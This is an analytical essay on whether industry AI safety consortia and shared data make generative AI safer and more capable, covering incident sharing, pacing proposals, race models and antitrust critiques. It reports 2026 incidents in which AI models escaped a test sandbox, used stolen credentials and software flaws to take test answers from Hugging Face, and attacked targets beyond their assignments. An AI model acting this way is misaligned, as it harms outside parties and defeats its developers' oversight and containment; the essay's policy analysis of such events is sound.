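# Industry collaboration on AI safety and shared data: do consortia make generative AI more ethical and more capable?

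## What AI companies share, and through which bodies

An industry consortium is a standing body through which competing companies share information, tools, data or rules. Several have formed around generative models, AI systems that produce new text, images, sound or computer code after learning the patterns in very large collections of existing material. The companies that build these models compete for customers but face the same attackers, the same harmful uses (such as fraud and sexual images of children) and the same gaps in their data. If one company solves one of these problems and keeps the solution to itself, its rivals' users remain exposed.

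Two disclosures in the summer of 2026 illustrate the overlap, since OpenAI and its direct competitor Anthropic had both run cyber tests that reached real systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), OpenAI reported on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a closed test environment, during an internal trial of their hacking ability. The models then used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Between the two announcements, the chipmaker Nvidia and its partners launched a consortium, the Open Secure AI Alliance, to build shared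 defences.

Much of this cooperation concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large developers, uses a more exact definition for membership purposes. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as one that outperforms, on common benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. This threshold rises as models improve, and a model can meet it without being the best in the world. The Forum deliberately made the definition broad so that more developers could take part.

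### Five things that rivals hold in common

AI companies share through several quite different arrangements, which vary in what a company hands over and who else is affected. Evidence that one arrangement works is not evidence that the others do.

Reports on threats and vulnerabilities are the clearest example of what AI companies share. Members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to exchange them in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A report might describe a jailbreak (an input that gets a model past its safeguards), a group trying to steal a model, or a dangerous ability that a developer has found in its own system. Sharing these reports can reveal more about the sender than it may seem. THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a scheme that members of the Open Secure AI Alliance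 proposed in August 2026. Under SAFE, the evidence from an incident could include prompts, logs, configurations, versions of the model and its safeguards, credentials and records of who approved what. A rival would learn a good deal from this evidence about how the company builds and supervises its AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on their own, and a lawyer suing the company would also find it useful.

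There is therefore an obvious reason to keep reports to SAFE confidential, and the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Outsiders benefit if a second company fixes a vulnerability before the attacker tries it there. SAFE would notify the organisations that an incident affected, but a customer could not use the confidential reports to find out which developer had the most incidents. By contrast, the AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, lets researchers and developers use its reports of AI failures. It has more than 1,000 of them, according to Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership*.

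A company that shares a testing method gives rivals free engineering and perhaps a small advantage in finding faults. Microsoft shared a method when it gave the alliance PyRIT, its toolkit for identifying risks in AI systems. A company that publishes its test results also gives competitors' sales staff its worst scores, so companies may be more willing to share methods. A shared method gives a small developer tests it lacked the resources to write, but a buyer choosing between two products gains little until the scores are published too. However, if many companies rely on one test, a fault that it misses goes unnoticed at all of them.

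Good training data is a large part of what makes one model better than another, so a company that puts it into a data pool (data from several companies that all of them can use, whether it is stored in one place or kept by each owner) directly helps its competitors. Data for detecting harmful content has much less commercial value. Companies can share it without passing the content around by using hash matching, which finds copies of known harmful files by comparing short fingerprints of them. In either case, the people whose pictures, messages or medical records are in the pool carry a privacy risk, though they have no seat in the consortium. A company's willingness to share also depends on what it sells. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* pledges open models, model weights and data to the alliance and urges companies and governments to pay for shared datasets.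 Nvidia makes its money chiefly from chips, so it benefits when others build more models, while a company that sells access to its own model does not benefit in this way.

Companies write both ethical norms and technical standards together, but the two bind them in different ways. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attending. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles are not meant to shape future regulation. Endorsing such a norm limits a company's freedom of action only to the extent that the company follows it.

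Companies have a stronger reason to follow a technical standard, because a product that ignores it may not work with other products. In return, they give up the chance to lock customers into their own formats. Many companies evidently think this worthwhile. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026), which promotes open standards that let agents from different makers work together, grew to 305 members less than a year after its launch in December 2025. Users gain compatible products, but people who had no say in the rules still have to live with ones that suit the companies that wrote them. The same worry applies to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Too many rules can also confuse the people they should help. The head of research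 at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, complained that students who ask which AI security framework to follow get different answers from sources they respect. The institute has since joined other framework writers in a group called MOSAIC to work on the problem.

Finally, companies may agree on what not to build or how long to wait. A pacing agreement, in which developers limit how fast they build or release more capable models, demands far more of members than any report or standard does, because they give up revenue and possibly their lead. The public might gain time to prepare for new risks, but it might also get useful products later and at higher prices. Competition authorities normally treat agreements among rivals to limit output as harmful. Existing promises are much weaker than a promise to hold back new models. Under the Paris call for AI safety and security, ten AI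 companies, including Anthropic, Mistral, OpenAI and Cohere, promised to shut their systems down when things go wrong, give early warnings and allow some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign, and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

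### The main bodies

Partnership on AI is the oldest of the general consortia. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, but its bylaws require as many board directors from non-profit organisations as from companies. Directors oversee strategy but do not decide the outcome of individual projects. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that this keeps them from dictating findings that a founding company might dislike. Corporate donors supplied 53% of the consortium's revenue and philanthropy the other 47%, according to the *PAI annual report 2025* (2026).

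The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower base. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, which reserves no seats for universities, charities or user groups. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The criteria in the Forum's *Membership* also require it to publish guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, run safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and commit money for at least three years.

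More than a dozen technology companies announced the Coalition for Secure AI at a security conference on 18 July 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024). OASIS Open, a standards organisation, hosts it. Chen and Wu's *CoSAI establishment sees Intel, Google, and IBM joining* describes its purpose as supplying guidelines and tools for AI systems that are secure by design. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which began two years later, also works on security but insists on open models and tools that defenders can inspect and run themselves. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, took over the alliance's governance in September 2026.

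| Body | Began | Members | What they share | Entry terms and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | More than 140 organisations in 17 countries, including companies, universities and charities | Ethical guidance, case studies, incident database | Board approves applicants; companies make a yearly contribution; no stated penalty |
| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Threat and vulnerability reports, safety practices | Safety record and three years' funding; no stated penalty |
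| Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* | 2024 | Founders include Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Security guidelines and tools | Anyone may contribute technical work; companies can sponsor |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | 2026 | More than 120 organisations, including Amazon, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia | Open security tools, models and data; incident reports if SAFE goes ahead | Linux Foundation vets applicants; SAFE avoids blame and enforcement |

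The table lists the Coalition for Secure AI under the title of Google's launch announcement, which names its founders. AI News' *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) by OASIS* says that technical contributors are welcome to join. Four narrower consortia each work on a single problem. The Tech Coalition brings companies together to fight online child sexual abuse, MLCommons publishes common benchmarks, and ROOST builds open-source tools for online safety. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, maintains a standard for recording where an image or video came from, an idea that grew out of conversations among Partnership on AI's members in 2019.

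These bodies control their members mostly through admission. The Frontier Model Forum can turn away a company without a safety record, but its published criteria include no penalty for a member that later lowers its standards. Partnership on AI also approves applicants and has no stated sanction for partners that ignore its guidance. The Open Secure AI Alliance vets applicants too, but it depends on its members' goodwill. According to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval and that "market drivers" would always make some members ask whether sharing was in their interest.

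Membership also overlaps, though unevenly. Amazon and Microsoft belong to all four bodies in the table. OpenAI and Google belong to all but the Open Secure AI Alliance, even though both signed the open letter that led to it. Anthropic is a member of the Frontier Model Forum and a founder of the Coalition for Secure AI, but is not on Partnership on AI's 2025 list of partners.

### Two senses of "improve"

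Whether consortia improve generative AI depends on whether improvement means better ethics or better functionality, since one can improve while the other gets worse. Ethics improves when measured harms or rule breaches fall below a baseline. Functionality improves when a model or product performs better on a stated measure, such as accuracy, speed or the share of tasks it completes.

A safeguard that stops criminals from getting help with hacking can also make an AI tool useless to their victim. By NVIDIA's account, this happened to Hugging Face while it was investigating the July break-in. Closed AI tools could not distinguish attackers from defenders and blocked essential forensic work, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), to analyse more than 17,000 actions. NVIDIA tells the story to argue for open models, so some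 caution is in order. Still, the conflict is real enough, because the safeguard may have prevented harm even though it made the tools fail at the work Hugging Face needed.

A database of more than 1,000 reports of AI failures does not show whether AI has become more harmful, because the number of reports also rises when more people use AI or when more of them report failures. A better measure would be a rate, such as harmful outputs per million requests, from the same test before and after a company adopts a shared practice.

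Counts of adopters are weaker still. In 2024, 16 organisations, including Adobe, the BBC, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, described how they had adopted Partnership on AI's framework for synthetic media (images, sound and video that AI generates or alters). Their case studies show that they acted, but an organisation can follow a framework faithfully without reducing the number of people deceived by fake videos. Partnership on AI has now promised an annual report on whether organisations' actions are producing real-world results. It is launching this report in its tenth year, which suggests that little of this measurement existed before.

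### Why cause is hard to show

If a study found that models from Frontier Model Forum members produced fewer harmful outputs than models from other developers, that would not show that the Forum caused the difference. The Forum admits only companies that already publish risk guidelines and run safety reviews, so its members would probably have looked better than other developers on the day they joined. The qualities that lead companies to apply may also be the ones that make their models safer.

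Comparing the same company before and after it joined avoids part of this difficulty, but timing then becomes a problem. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed days after the Hugging Face break-in was disclosed. If its members have fewer incidents in 2027, the cause might be the alliance, or it might be alarm at the break-in, which would have led security teams to recheck their configurations with or without a consortium. Amazon and Microsoft each have four memberships, so it would also be unclear which one had helped.

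Confidentiality hides the evidence that could settle such questions. To trace an effect, a researcher would need to know what one company reported, which others received the report, and what they changed as a result. Companies report only because they are promised secrecy, and that secrecy keeps the researcher from learning these facts. The SAFE draft envisions publishing some of the output, including reusable tests and rules for detecting attacks. An outsider could then see that a warning had led to a new test, but would still need the companies' cooperation to find out who used it.

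Researchers also lack a natural comparison group. Leading developers outside a given consortium differ from those inside it in country, size, or readiness to release open-weight models, and any of these could affect safety on its own. The comparison is harder still when a consortium publishes its work freely. A company can use the Coalition for Secure AI's guidelines without joining, so a good defence may spread to non-members. Comparing members with non-members would then show little difference even though the sharing had worked.

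## The case for pooling knowledge, data and rules

Supporters of pooling argue mostly from incentives because the effects of a consortium are hard to trace. They say competing companies will share too little safety knowledge, build too fast and spend too little on research that rivals can copy, even if each company acts sensibly in its own interest. If so, joint action would leave both the companies and the public better off. The arguments need separate treatment because someone could accept the one about secrecy and reject the one about speed.

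### Knowledge that a company can give away and still have

Safety knowledge is what economists call a non-rival good, because a company that tells a rival how to block a jailbreak can still block it. If only one developer knows the fix, the others must waste money rediscovering it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the savings from collaboration. Developers that share test methods avoid duplicating work, and those that report accidents and near-misses help others avoid the same mistakes. Developers that test each other's models can find faults that a company's own staff overlook, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in a 2025 pilot.

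Sharing helps most where different models have the same weaknesses. They probably do, because developers train on much of the same public text and use similar methods. The incidents of July 2026 also suggest shared weaknesses. According to Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026), a configuration error let OpenAI's agents out of their test environment, and the same kind of error was behind Anthropic's incidents. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, and that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. These few incidents do not show how often weaknesses recur, but they suggest that developers could learn from each other's accident reports.

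A company that shares its knowledge may lose the advantage that came with it. Amodei himself wants AI companies to compete on safety, and if customers pay more for a safer model, a company that shares its safeguards gives up sales. Attackers can also use a description of a weakness until every developer has fixed it, so each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for urgent warnings about a common fault, and weaker for safeguards that attract customers.

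For the same reason, the argument for pooling is stronger for abuse-detection data than for training data, where much also depends on whether pooling produces better models.

### Why careful companies might still race

A company gives up far more by slowing down than by sending a report. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition could turn safety into a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all took care but each has a reason not to. The table shows this problem for two companies. The first number in each cell is Company 1's gain and the second is Company 2's, in arbitrary units.

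| | Company 2 is careful | Company 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Company 1 races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Company 2 is careful, Company 1 gets 3 for being careful and 4 for racing. If Company 2 races, Company 1 gets 0 for being careful and 1 for racing. Company 1 therefore does better by racing either way, and Company 2 can reason in the same way. Both race and get 1, when they could have had 3 by both being careful. Neither has made a mistake, and the result would be the same even if both sincerely wanted AI to be safe.

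This can change if the companies face the same choice with every new model. Suppose each stays careful until the other races, then races for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a company gives the next round compared with the present one. Staying careful forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Racing brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying careful is therefore worth at least as much as racing when δ is at least 1/3.

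This assumes that each company sees at once what the other is doing. If racing goes unnoticed for k rounds, the company that races gets 4 in each of them, and care is the better choice only if δᵏ is at least 1/3. For two rounds δ must be at least 0.58, and for four rounds at least 0.76. Quick detection lets less patient companies keep an agreement, which is why supporters care so much about verification. But repetition doesn't help in a last round. A company that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has no later punishment to fear. This is awkward for supporters who think that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, because they have the most reason to expect a last round.

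The payoffs are also open to dispute. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives a reason to doubt the 4, because it argues that a developer who wins by rushing faces the same risk of losing control as everyone else. If we replace the 4 with a 2, Company 1 does best to be careful when Company 2 is careful and to race when Company 2 races. Both companies can then choose to be careful without any threat of punishment, provided that each is confident the other will do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states instead of two companies, has a similar case called "Trust", in which both sides would like a mutual pause but each fears that the other will exploit it.

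Amodei gives a reason to doubt that being the only careful company is worth 0. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which care attracts staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and reports that those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If being the only careful company is worth 2 instead of 0, and racing against a careful rival is also worth only 2, then care is the best choice whatever the rival does, and companies need no agreement. Amodei does not go that far, since he admits that the effect works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), argues that Anthropic's lead induces others to race towards superintelligence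 as well as better practices.

Askell and her colleagues organise their remedies around five factors that affect whether companies cooperate. Cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other more, gain more from mutual care, and lose more from mutual racing. It is also more likely when a company loses less by being the only careful one, or gains less by being the only one to race. They warn that much work remains to establish whether the cooperation problem arises at all for different kinds and numbers of developers.

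*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) allows for degrees of care, which is less crude than a two-way choice between care and racing. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

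Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one of n teams cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, where e is enmity. Since the team wins one time in n anyway, the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and the risk with five teams drops to 60%.

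Armstrong and his colleagues conclude that it would help to build trust, share discoveries and merge teams into joint projects, which is close to what a consortium's supporters want. Their results on information are less welcome to those supporters. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
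|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners. A consortium could therefore make its members less careful by telling them how far their rivals have got, but a report on how to fix a jailbreak gives them no reason to take more risks. Real companies test their own models, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In this example, openness makes no difference at the higher level of enmity but reduces the danger at the lower level. The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, and no team gets a second chance.

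### Research that a rival can copy

Even without a race, a company may spend too little on research if others can use the results. The spillover is the share of a company's research gain that its rivals get without paying. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) works out when joint research is better than separate research.

Two identical firms sell the same product. The price is P = a − bQ, where Q is their total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Each firm starts with a unit cost of A, which research lowers to A − x(own) − βx(rival). Here x(own) is the firm's own research, x(rival) is its rival's, and β is the spillover, between 0 and 1. Research costs γx²/2, so each further cut in unit cost is more expensive than the last. The firms first choose how much research to do, then compete on output.

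We can solve the model backwards. Once the firms know their costs, each sells

q = [a − A + (2 − β)x(own) + (2β − 1)x(rival)] / 3b

and earns bq² before it pays for research. If each firm chooses its research alone to maximise its own profit, both choose

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)].

If they cooperate on research only, they choose the amount that maximises their combined profit but still compete for customers. Each then does

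x = (a − A)(1 + β) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²].

With a − A = 10, b = 1 and γ = 2, the results are as follows.

| Spillover β | Research per firm, alone | Research per firm, together | Total output, alone | Total output, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.63 | 1.59 | 8.77 | 7.94 |
| 0.5 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 8.89 | 8.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 8.77 | 10.42 |

The threshold at β = 0.5 comes from the term (2β − 1) in the output equation. Above 0.5, a firm's research helps its rival on balance. A firm acting alone ignores that benefit, while cooperating firms count it and do more research. Below 0.5, a firm's research mainly takes customers from its rival. Cooperating firms count that loss, so they do less research and buyers pay more. Printing errors in the 1988 article, including a reversed inequality, obscured the result for small spillovers until d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected them in 1990.

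For generative AI, the model supports some kinds of joint research, such as work on safety testing, and counts against others. A published testing method has a high spillover because any developer can adopt it. A secret training method has a low spillover, so two developers that planned such research together would have a reason to do less of it.

The gains also depend on whether companies plan research together or only share the results. Suppose a consortium raises β from 0.2 to 0.8 by making its members publish, but lets each set its own budget. Research per firm falls from 2.63 to 1.75. Each firm's unit cost falls by 3.16 in both cases, because it gets more from its rival's research, so the members spend less on research without making any more progress. If they also set their budgets jointly, the cut in unit cost grows to 5.63. On this reasoning, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund,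 which pays for independent research, can add progress that the Forum's exchange of reports cannot.

The 1988 model assumes that firms are the same size. Lukatch and Plasmans (2000), in *R&D and Production Behavior of Asymmetric Duopoly Subject to Knowledge Spillovers*, extended it to unequal firms, which better describes an industry that contains both Google and small start-ups. The model also assumes that firms do all their research jointly or all of it separately. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, firms do both at once, and the joint share lies between 20% and 80% of the total and rises with spillovers. Research in the 1988 model only makes a product cheaper, whereas safety research also protects people who never buy the product, so the model probably understates what the public gains from it. The favourable result also depends on the firms remaining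 rivals when they sell. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin distinguish this from collusion that extends to the product itself, and a consortium's members might also cooperate on more than research.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei applies the collective action argument to the speed of AI development, where an agreement would require the greatest sacrifice from developers. He gives two reasons for acting now. The first is that AI has begun to help build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he thinks this has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents pursued targets that nobody had given them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally disobedient swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

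Il Foglio objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off the agents' usual safeguards for the test. Both objections are fair, and they make the deadline much less credible. They weaken the rest of the argument less, because OpenAI had meant to contain those agents and failed.

Amodei rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because developers had nothing useful to do with the time. The models of that period could not deceive or attack coherently, so experiments on them would have revealed little. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment, meaning research to make models behave as people intend, would greatly reduce the risk. He would let developers keep training models but wants them to coordinate a slowdown, so that none has to give up a commercial advantage to take part. The AI Futures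 Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing the frontier as moderating when AIs above a specified level of capability are developed within a given jurisdiction.

The first of the three steps in his plan is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside experts, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that its own staff have. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei reported in November that the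 work had begun.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The payoff table supports him. An evaluator may detect racing sooner, but if nobody then acts, the company keeps its payoff of 4. A fine worth 2 would reduce the payoffs for racing from 4 to 2 and from 1 to −1, which would make care the better choice whatever the rival did. Amodei seems to accept much of this, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every frontier company. His November essay also calls for legislation on testing and auditing. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account of that essay, governments could block a model's release, or even its training, if the risk were unacceptable.

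The second step, democratic coordination, is the pacing agreement itself. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the United States, this may require a waiver of antitrust law. The law firm Holland & Knight describes a possible checkpoint in which a model that could exploit software flaws unaided at a certain success rate would have to pass agreed alignment tests before its developer went further. The companies might also limit computing power, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

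Critics have asked how anyone would measure compliance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* sees self-interest, predicting that the burden would fall on new companies and protect Anthropic. Amodei had already answered this kind of charge in August, telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue. That addresses the worry about start-ups better than the one about customers, who would wait longer for better models whichever companies the rules covered.

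When the September essay appeared, Infobae also objected that Anthropic had promised to let others watch it but had not promised to slow down alone. Amodei said by the end of November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This is some evidence that a company will slow down to take more care before its rivals agree to do the same. Six weeks is a fairly short delay, though, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway.

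Common standards are less demanding for companies than a speed limit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in July 2026. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, lists him with Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among those who endorsed variations of Amodei's plan within hours. The general argument for a standards body is that companies cannot be compared if they test their models in different ways. Felstead argues that a shared standard raises the minimum level of safety and makes audits possible. It could also provide the confidence missing in the "Trust" case, since a company would know what its rivals had to do before a release. However, a developer that does not join can still release sooner.

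Musk was supportive, but he thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would protect people from misuse of a released model, but it would not address Amodei's main worry, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside a developer's own tests.

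The last step, global coordination, would bring in China and other authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei likens to the SALT treaties that limited nuclear missiles. According to the article, satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The article adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Evaluators inside the data centre could tell the difference, so Amodei's first step matters to his last one, but Chinese and American developers would both have to let them in.

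## The case against: cartels, weak promises and shared mistakes

Supporters of pooling think companies neglect safety because they compete. Critics think competition also gives companies a reason to take care, and that rivals who sit on the same committee may compete less. They also ask who can afford to follow the rules a consortium writes, whether promises take the place of laws, and what happens when every company makes the same mistake. A consortium could answer one of these objections without answering the others.

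### When rivals agree on safety

AI companies compete in the same areas where they cooperate on safety. According to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*, a company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether and when a competitor's model can go on sale.

Suppose three companies agree that any model able to solve more than 40% of a set of hacking tasks must have four months of extra testing before release. Company A's new model solves 38% of the tasks and Company B's solves 45%. A releases its model at once while B waits, so for four months A's customers cannot switch to B's new model. With a threshold of 35% both companies would have waited, and with 50% neither would. If A knew its own score when it helped choose the threshold, it could have chosen one that delayed only its rival. A could have done this without mentioning prices, and it could defend 40% on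 safety grounds because B's model is better at hacking.

Companies can also agree not to outdo one another. Suppose two companies each earn $50 million and could add a safeguard that costs $10 million. A company that adds it alone wins business worth $15 million from its rival. Company 1's earnings, in millions, come first in each cell.

| | Company 2 adds the safeguard | Company 2 leaves it out |
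|---|---|---|
| Company 1 adds the safeguard | 40, 40 | 55, 35 |
| Company 1 leaves it out | 35, 55 | 50, 50 |

Each company earns more by adding the safeguard, whatever the other does. Both therefore add it and earn 40, when they could have earned 50 by agreeing to leave it out. The companies face the same dilemma as in the race that supporters describe, except that here competition leads them to add the safeguard and an agreement would remove it. According to the French technology site Clubic, Roger Alford, a former senior official in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, calls such an agreement quality manipulation. Carmakers in Europe paid about a billion dollars in fines after they worked together on cutting emissions and then agreed not to go beyond the legal requirements.

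Lande and Marvel (2000), in *The Three Types of Collusion*, explain why this kind of agreement is easy to miss. They distinguish collusion over prices, collusion against rivals, and collusion over the rules of competition. When firms collude over the rules, each still sets its own prices, but they have all agreed to something that weakens competition. Grocery stores did this when they agreed not to double the value of manufacturers' coupons.

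Verification can also help this kind of collusion, because it lets companies quickly see who has done more than the agreed minimum. The American Conservative compares Amodei's embedded evaluators to the published rates that railway cartels lobbied for, which let each railway see whether another was secretly offering discounts.

The second table depends on customers noticing the safeguard and paying for it. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks they do. In response to calls for a coordinated slowdown, he argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product. If he is right, companies can make safe products without an agreement. But customers have much less reason to pay for the protection of other people. Hugging Face was not a customer using OpenAI's test agents when they attacked it, and a company that prevents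 such an attack wins little business. The critics' argument is therefore strong for harms to users, such as leaked data, and weaker for harms to outsiders.

David Lawrence, a former policy director of the same antitrust division, goes further in defence of agreements, arguing that an agreement that prevents a catastrophe increases output, presumably because a catastrophe would take products off the market. His argument holds only if the agreement does prevent a catastrophe, which is hard to establish beforehand. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, suggested in 2026 that the authorities should ask whether a collaboration restricts output, coordinates prices, excludes rivals or suppresses innovation. By those criteria, exchanging test methods looks harmless, while a joint slowdown needs a good deal of justification. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit described in Scripps News' *Lawsuit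 says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) already claim that a slowdown may have harmed paying subscribers.

According to Lawfare, a site on law and national security, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This offer does not prove that its motive is safety. Giving up sales of its most profitable products makes a company appear to care about safety, but a joint pause would also let every developer spend less on training without falling behind.

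Companies' behavior after they adopt a common standard would be better evidence. If they keep adding and advertising safeguards beyond the standard, it is a minimum and they are still competing on safety. If several members drop stricter measures they had already planned, the critics are probably right. For release thresholds, it would help most to know whether the committee chose the number before its members knew their scores, and which companies then had to delay a release.

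### Rules that newcomers cannot afford

A rule that raises a leading company's costs can still increase its profits. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows this for a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. If a rule makes production more expensive for the small firms, they produce less and the price rises, so the dominant firm earns more on everything it sells. Unlike a firm that sells below cost to ruin its rivals, the dominant firm does not have to lose money first, and it profits even if no rival goes out of business.

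Suppose the rule raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, by m. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by

m / [1 + ε / ((1 − σ)εₛ)].

Here σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms' output grows. The dominant firm profits from the rule if its own average cost rises by less than the price does. With a market share of 80%, ε = 0.5 and εₛ = 2, a rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost raises the price by $4, so the dominant firm gains even if the rule costs it $3 a unit. With a market share of 50%, the price would rise by $6, because the small firms supply more of the market.

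Safety audits mostly work differently, because their cost depends little on how many customers a company has. A $5 million audit is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $50 billion and half for one with $10 million. The small company may never enter the market, a possibility Salop and Scheffman also allow for. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a partisan opinion piece, argues that legal liability grows with what a product does and so would cost Anthropic more than audits would. It objects that Amodei's September essay asks for audits but does not mention product liability.

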